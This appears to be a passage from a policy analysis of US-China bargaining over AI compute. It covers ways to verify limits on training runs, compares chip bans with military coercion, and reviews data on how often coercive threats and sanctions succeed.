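Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that a more ambitious agenda would achieve much. VOA reports that he told a panel the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. McGuire still thinks the dialogue could build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

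### How governments could check compute

If the United States and China promised to limit their largest training runs, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Every way of getting that evidence can miss violations and reveals some secrets.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Differences between a state's list and suppliers' records | Chips that no shared record covers | Where the state keeps its compute |
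| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings and the heat they give off | Small or well-hidden sites, and what the chips are running | Little that rivals cannot already photograph |
| Power, heat and network monitoring | Whether chips are running, with clues about the type of work | The exact work, especially where different chips share a building | How busy a company is and when |
| Chip location checks | Chips that have left an approved area | Who is using the chips over the internet | The position of chips at secret sites |
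| Inspections and cameras | Chips that someone has added, removed or altered | Sites that inspectors do not know about | Equipment, layout and security |
| Records of training runs | A run that differs from what its developer declared | Runs on undeclared chips | Training methods, and possibly data and model weights |

#### Finding the chips

Inspectors can compare a declaration with other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using public statements and private documents from companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides AI chips. It also recommends checking information about the design of data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear plants. These checks could help ensure that nobody had built hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

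Smuggling makes any Chinese declaration of AI chips hard to check. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling cover such a wide range that China could leave several hundred thousand chips out of its declaration without contradicting them. American officials could be more confident about chips that inspectors had tracked from the factory, but China would have to open Huawei's production to inspectors as well.

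Satellites can help find large undeclared sites, especially if inspectors can then visit them. They are less useful if a developer spreads its training over many small clusters, which is becoming more practical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still reveal such a project.

A location check could show whether a chip had left the country that received it. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away, too close to be in mainland China. A slower answer does not show that the chip is farther away, because a busy network could have delayed it.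 The check also cannot show whether a Chinese company is renting the chip from abroad, and someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine.

Beijing would probably be suspicious of location checks, since its internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about tracking. A location check doesn't need a remote off switch, but a buyer would have to trust that the chip didn't contain one.

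#### Finding out what the chips are doing

Large training runs can leave traces outside the chips, such as power use, heat and network traffic. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have monitors measure these to help check that data centres were not carrying out forbidden training. The measurements can suggest what a data centre is doing but not prove it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), monitoring is difficult where a data centre mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips and other kinds. For instance, if the newer chips do twice as many calculations per unit of electricity, the same meter reading could reflect different amounts of computing, depending on which chips were running.

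If monitors could not be confident about what some chips were doing, the treaty would require the owner to switch them off, and monitors would use inspectors or other approved methods to confirm that they stayed off. A shutdown is much easier to check than a limit on use and reveals almost nothing about the owner's models. But the owner can't use the chips while they are off, so a government would accept a shutdown only for chips it could do without or under a very far-reaching agreement.

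Records of training runs could allow more use of compute. At regular intervals, a developer could save its model's weights and give inspectors a cryptographic hash of each copy, the same kind of code Anthropic used to prove that it knew about software flaws. Inspectors could later choose a stretch of the run, repeat the calculations from one saved copy and check whether they reached the next. The developer could not easily substitute a false history after handing over the hashes. Results can vary slightly between chips, so inspectors would have to allow a margin of error. They would also need the data and weights for the part they repeated, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. To limit the risk of leaks, they could do the work on a secure computer in the developer's building.

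#### Inspecting without revealing too much

Some methods need little new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, monitors could start checking the chips that go in and out of data centres within two years. They could use existing fences and cameras if both sides were able to monitor that equipment. START, the US-Soviet treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, included similar monitoring at missile plants. Cameras inside a data centre could then show whether anyone had moved or altered the chips.

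Inspectors could also check a sample of machines instead of every one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they check randomly chosen chips or racks for interference with remote monitoring equipment. If a company had tampered with 1% of the racks in a very large data centre, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered rack. If it had tampered with only one rack in a thousand, they would have a 26% chance, but so few racks would add little to a large training run.

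Governments and companies have resisted inspections before. The Soviet Union objected to on-site inspection during the Cold War, so the arms-control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and spying. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have similar secrets. Iran's threats also show the danger of listing data centres, since an enemy could use the list to choose targets.

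Monitoring computers themselves also has a Cold War precedent. The United States and its allies let the Soviet Union buy some Western computers for civilian research, on conditions that allowed the supplier to check how they were used. The United States would not rely on such checks for the most powerful machines. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let Control Data, an American manufacturer, sell its Cyber 76 supercomputer to Soviet weather forecasters, out of concern that the Soviet Union could use it for military purposes.

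In the 1970s, a supplier could check a single large computer in a known room, and the buyer needed the supplier's parts and engineers to keep it running. AI chips are small and easy to move, there are millions of them, and their owners need much less help from the manufacturer. Renting out chips instead of selling them restores some of that dependence, but the November rule restricts the rentals that could have given Washington this kind of oversight.

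## How bargaining over compute differs from military coercion

Scholars developed most theories of coercion to explain war. Almost every feature that makes a chip ban look very unlike war also appears in some form of military coercion. A ban kills nobody, takes months to cause harm, depends on private companies and ends when an official signs a new rule.

| Supposed difference in threats to withhold compute | Closest military counterexample | Kind or degree? |
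|---|---|---|
| The target loses access and growth, not lives | Naval blockade | Degree |
| The harm arrives slowly | Naval blockade | Degree |
| The sender can undo the harm | Mobilisation, which a state can call off | Degree |
| Using the threat weakens it | Secret weapons that lose their value once used | Degree |
| Companies own the assets | Private military contractors | Close to kind |
| Outsiders suffer | Blockades that stop neutral ships | Degree |
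| Rivals can't see what the other side has | Submarines and covert forces | Degree |
| Nobody agrees on thresholds | Covert forces and disputed borders | Degree |

The table leaves out Iran's threats to strike data centres, which are ordinary military coercion with an unusual target.

### Access, speed and reversal

Blockades are the form of military coercion most similar to compute restrictions, because both work by cutting off supplies. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, count blockades as economic sanctions, alongside tariffs, export controls and frozen assets. An ordinary embargo stops a country from trading with the state that imposes it, whereas a blockade stops it from trading with anyone. American chip controls fall between the two, because they also apply to manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea. The main difference is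 that states enforce chip controls by prosecuting smugglers, while they enforce blockades with military force and may sink ships that try to get through.

Compute threats also vary widely in speed. A provider can end a rental within a day, while a ban on new chips takes effect gradually as the target's existing chips fall behind. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, warns that AI-enabled weapons could punish a target so fast that the sender couldn't stop when the target complied, which would undermine reassurance. By contrast, the sender can lift a chip ban before it has done most of its damage, though the target can use that time to find other suppliers.

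Reversing a ban may achieve less than it seems. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, point out that firms do most of the trading that governments restrict. If a sanction stops $3 million of trade a year, the target's loss is what it costs its firms to find new partners, change their business or close, rather than $3 million every year until the sanction ends. After adjusting, firms could face the same cost again if they went back to their old suppliers.

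Suppose a government would lose 5 by giving in to a demand, and its economy would suffer a one-time loss of 8 in adjusting to sanctions. The government should give in if the threat is believable. But suppose it holds out, perhaps because it expects weak enforcement, and its firms then have to adjust. Giving in afterwards would lose it another 5 and recover none of the 8, so the sanctions no longer give the sender leverage.

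This argument fits ordinary goods better than advanced chips. A Chinese developer that switches to Huawei's processors rewrites its software once, but it has less computing power for as long as Huawei lags behind Nvidia. Lifting the ban would therefore still benefit Beijing, though less as Huawei catches up.

Military threats can also weaken with use. A state that attacks through a secret flaw in an enemy's software shows the enemy what to repair. The threat of further bombing lasts longer, because each raid is evidence that the attacker will continue and some targets usually remain. A state that imposes a complete embargo has no further restrictions to threaten, which is one reason to tighten restrictions in steps.

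### Companies and bystanders

Ownership comes closest to a difference in kind. A company ordered to stop selling chips may obey, lobby against the order, look for a loophole or smuggle, whereas a soldier who disobeys an order commits a serious offence. Morgan and Kobayashi therefore think that announcing a sanction means almost nothing unless the government can investigate and prosecute violators. Lonergan adds that a state may use companies to deter a rival or may need to deter the companies themselves, and that companies' interests can differ from the government's.

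Nvidia would earn money from the customers Washington wants it to refuse, whereas the private contractors that help fight and supply wars are paid by the government that gives them orders. A rival judging an American threat over chips therefore has to estimate how well Washington can control its own companies, which it seldom has to do when the threat involves an air force.

Bargaining over compute and military coercion can both harm outsiders. The November rule threatens the business of data-centre operators in Malaysia, blockades hurt neutral shippers, and fallout from a nuclear war could reach countries that took no part in it. The two differ more in how much outside help the coercing state needs. The United States can bomb a country on its own, but its chip controls work only if Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch companies comply.

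Past sanctions suggest that help from other countries matters. Among cases with a known outcome, Morgan and colleagues found that the target gave way at least partly in 51% of cases where several countries acted together and 31% where one acted alone. Some of this gap may exist because countries are more willing to join an effort that looks likely to succeed.

### Visibility and thresholds

Armed forces hide submarines and special forces, so secrecy is not unique to AI models. But according to Lonergan, even a model's own engineers struggle to trace how it reached an answer. A government may therefore misjudge its own capability as well as its rival's. Generals have also misjudged armies that had never fought, but they could at least inspect the equipment.

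Some military thresholds, such as an invasion or a nuclear explosion, are easy to recognise, but rivals have no agreed equivalent for compute. Lonergan thinks that deterring a particular use of military AI would be easier than deterring its development, because nobody can reliably tell when development has passed a critical point. Similarly, great powers have failed to deter hacking in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks.

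Military disputes can be just as unclear, because covert forces blur the line between peace and invasion, and two governments may disagree about what the existing situation is. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) describes a dispute over American threats to China in the 1950s. Washington saw them as deterrence to protect Taiwan, but two critics argued that for Beijing they were compellence, because they forced it to accept the division of its country.

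Sechser counts a threat as compellent only if it demands a change to something that has materially happened. This excludes China's 1950 warning that American troops should not enter North Korea, because Washington had approved the advance but the troops had not yet crossed. By the same test, China's warning of 17 November 2026 was not compellence, because the chip rule took effect two days later. But withdrawing a published rule would have embarrassed Washington whether or not the rule was in force, and that embarrassment is one reason compellence is hard.

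### Must a threat put people at risk?

Washington can refuse a chip licence without putting any soldiers in danger. If a threat is believable only when the sender risks lives, rivals should discount most threats over compute. Research on drones and autonomous weapons bears directly on whether the sender must risk lives to be believed.

The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued in 2016 that threats of force are less effective when using force places little burden on the state making them. The United States had reduced the burden of war with drones, contractors, a volunteer army and borrowed money. Even a government that cared little about a dispute could therefore threaten force, so the threat was no evidence of its resolve. By Chamberlain's count, 55% of American compellent threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25% afterwards.

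Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, objects that these rates come from just 19 cases and that three of the Cold War successes are doubtful. In one of them, Syria stopped its 1970 invasion of Jordan because its tanks broke down and Jordan resisted fiercely. The United States had sent naval forces to the region, but to deter the Soviet Union. Reclassifying the three cases cuts the Cold War rate to 27%, almost the same as the later rate.

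Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt that a country will use force if doing so places little burden on it. In Libya in 2011, President Obama publicly ruled out ground troops, so Muammar Qaddafi knew how far the United States would go. The long ground war that might have frightened Qaddafi was still more than Washington was willing to bear. A government that takes great care to limit its own losses may reveal how little it will tolerate. Beijing could draw a similar conclusion each time Washington loosens a chip restriction that hurts Nvidia.

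Sterbenz and Trager (2019) argue in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that the effect of cheap weapons depends on the target. In their model, a state is willing to fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the cost of war. For example, a state with a 90% chance of winning a prize worth 10 expects to gain 9 before costs, so its threat to fight is a bluff if war would cost 12. If autonomous weapons reduce that cost to 2, the threat becomes genuine, and a weak target can see that it is genuine.

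A strong target can still bomb the sender's cities, so war would do the sender great harm even if its weapons were cheap. Moving drones to the border then shows little resolve, and stationing troops where they might die becomes a more informative signal. Sterbenz and Trager also expect states with autonomous weapons to make threats over smaller issues and to rely more on a reputation for carrying them out, which could lead to more wars. Their argument is theoretical, and they leave testing it to later research.

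Their reasoning, applied to chips, suggests that Washington can make believable threats to countries that cannot retaliate, with almost no harm to itself. With China, the main risk is that American factories might lose mineral supplies, and Washington shows resolve by accepting that risk. A threat over compute can therefore be believable without endangering anyone, but against an equal the sender must risk serious loss.

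An automated threat could also be believable because it leaves the sender less choice. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British Members of Parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help. The warning was either vague, an explicit nuclear threat under human control, or an explicit threat backed by an automated launch system.

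Both explicit threats were more believable than the vague one, and participants were more willing to give in to them. All three studies produced some evidence that automation made a threat more believable or more effective, but the results were inconsistent. The public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the politicians did not. Public support for military spending was also higher after the automated threat than after the vague one, so the sender might later face a better-armed opponent.

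Some American strategists want contracts that automatically reduce a customer's computing power after a violation. Automatic enforcement might make the penalty more believable without risking nuclear war. But Lonergan notes that autonomy can ruin reassurance, the target's confidence that it won't be punished if it complies, when the sender can't call off the punishment or the target suspects that the sender can't.

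### How often threats work

Sechser collected 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened military force. A threat succeeds in this dataset if the target complies with the main substance of the demand. The expulsion of Iraqi troops from Kuwait in 1991 does not count as a success, because the American-led coalition achieved it by fighting.

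The economic figures come from Morgan and colleagues' Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset. It covers 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which states threatened or imposed economic restrictions to change another country's policies. Morgan and Kobayashi later used the 625 threats for which there was enough information to test theories of bargaining.

| Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
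|---|---|---|
| 210 military threats | Full compliance | 41.4% |
| All 1,412 TIES cases | Target gives way fully or partly | 27.2% |
| 1,024 TIES cases with a known outcome | Target gives way fully or partly | 37.5% |
| The same 1,024 cases | Target gives way or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 56.3% |
| 625 threats of sanctions | Target gives way before sanctions begin | 21.4% |
| 285 sanctions that followed failed threats | Target gives way afterwards | 32.6% |

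Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises the success rate for economic coercion from 37.5% to 56.3%. Military threats have a higher success rate than most of the economic figures, even though Sechser counts only full compliance as success. This doesn't show that force works better, because nearly half the TIES cases are pure trade disputes and TIES includes vague demands that Sechser leaves out.

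Stronger states' threats succeeded less often in Sechser's data. Challengers that outspent their target on arms succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 60% for other challengers. Threats by nuclear powers against countries without nuclear weapons succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 46% for all other threats. Sechser has argued that targets resist powerful states because they fear further demands. Other scholars think powerful states ask for too much. Under either explanation, America's lead in chips would not guarantee that China concedes.

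The data offer some support for the view that costly signals work. Half of the threats that came with troop movements or other shows of force succeeded, compared with an eighth of the threats made without them. But states may mobilise mainly when they are ready to fight, so the show of force may not be what persuaded the target. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American presidents' compellent threats and mobilisations since 1970. Its results cast doubt on the standard theories about tying hands, sinking costs, reputation and assurances.

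### Threats that never enter the record

All these rates leave out cases in which coercion worked so well that nobody had to make a threat. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, explains that targets who would rather concede than suffer sanctions have reason to concede before the sanctions begin. Most successes should therefore come at the threat stage, and a study of imposed sanctions alone would understate how well coercion works.

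The evidence for this is mixed. In the full TIES dataset, 45% of successes, including negotiated settlements, came before any sanctions were imposed. In Morgan and Kobayashi's smaller sample, which excludes settlements, the share was 59%. The samples also differ because TIES includes sanctions that began without any recorded threat, which can succeed only after they start.

A target that expects a threat may also give way before anyone makes one, and then no dataset records the case. Imagine 100 disputes. In 30 of them, the weaker side gives way before it is threatened. In 40, the stronger side expects a threat to fail and doesn't make one. It makes a threat in the remaining 30, and 10 of those threats succeed. A researcher would see a success rate of 33%. Including the 30 cases where the weaker side gave way early would raise the rate to 67%, but also counting the 40 unmade threats as failures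 would lower it to 40%.

China may have deterred US action over compute without issuing a threat. By President Trump's account, fear of a quarrel with Beijing may have delayed American action against Megaspeed, the company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips.

Morgan and Kobayashi doubt that this kind of anticipation explains the record. If governments bargain by weighing each other's motives, threats should work more often when the issue matters greatly to the sender. In their data, those threats worked less often. They conclude that senders and targets pay little attention to each other, at least in the ways the models predict.

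Their measure allows another explanation. They treat an issue as important to the sender if it involves the target's military actions, a territorial dispute or the supply of weapons and materials to others. All three are also on their list of issues that matter greatly to the target. Threats over these issues may fail because the target cares about them just as much, which is what a bargaining theorist would expect.

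The success rate of past threats is a poor guide to bargaining over compute, because most of the main cases fall outside the datasets' definitions. TIES requires a demand, and the United States made none when it imposed chip controls in 2022. Sechser's dataset excludes threats between countries already at war, such as Iran's in March and April 2026, and deterrent threats, such as Iran's later ones. Only 20 of its 242 pairings of challenger and target involve two major powers. Washington and Beijing also threaten each other repeatedly, so each outcome affects the next, and they have had too few exchanges to calculate a reliable rate from those alone.

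### Linking compute to other disputes

Governments use linkage when they make their actions in one dispute depend on what happens in another. China ties chips to minerals, and the United States can tie chips to tariffs. Linkage may prevent escalation by giving each side more to lose and more to trade, but it may also turn a small dispute into a large one.

Suppose rival governments have separate disputes over chips and minerals, each with an independent 20% chance of breaking down in a given year. The chance that at least one breaks down is 36%, and the chance that both do is 4%. If the governments link the disputes, any breakdown will affect both, but suppose the higher stakes make them careful enough to cut the risk to 10%. Breakdowns then become rarer but larger, and the governments are better off only if a breakdown in both disputes does less than about five times the harm of a breakdown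 in one.

Linkage also gives governments a reason to create new disputes. A government could restrict a product it cares little about, then offer to lift the restriction in return for chips. Its rival has to guess which demands the government actually cares about.

Bargaining over compute is more dangerous when it is tied to military force. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to stop its expansion in Asia. Japan's reserves were shrinking, so its leaders had reason to fight before the oil ran out, and they attacked in December. A chip ban puts less pressure on China to fight because chips, unlike oil, can be used for years. China also makes some of its own chips, and a war over Taiwan would probably stop production at the plants that make the most advanced ones. The pressure would be much stronger if Beijing believed that falling behind in AI would leave it unable to resist American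 demands.

Economic and military threats tend to occur together. Using data on pairs of countries from 1945 to 2005, Morgan and Kobayashi found that a state was more likely to threaten sanctions against a country if the two already had a military dispute. This finding doesn't show whether the sanctions made war more likely or replaced it.

The 2025 exchange between Washington and Beijing is some evidence that linking compute to minerals and tariffs can limit escalation, since both governments withdrew their newest measures within weeks. They could do so because a licence or tariff is easy to suspend, unlike an attack. Even a threat of attack is harder to withdraw once made publicly.

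Keeping some issues apart can also help because, as Yoder notes, a state can bargain hard over one issue while reassuring its rival about others. The United States, for example, is in dispute with China over Taiwan but remains unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the rules of the world economy. If the United States tied chip policy to the Taiwan dispute, China might take any new chip rule as a sign of preparation for war.
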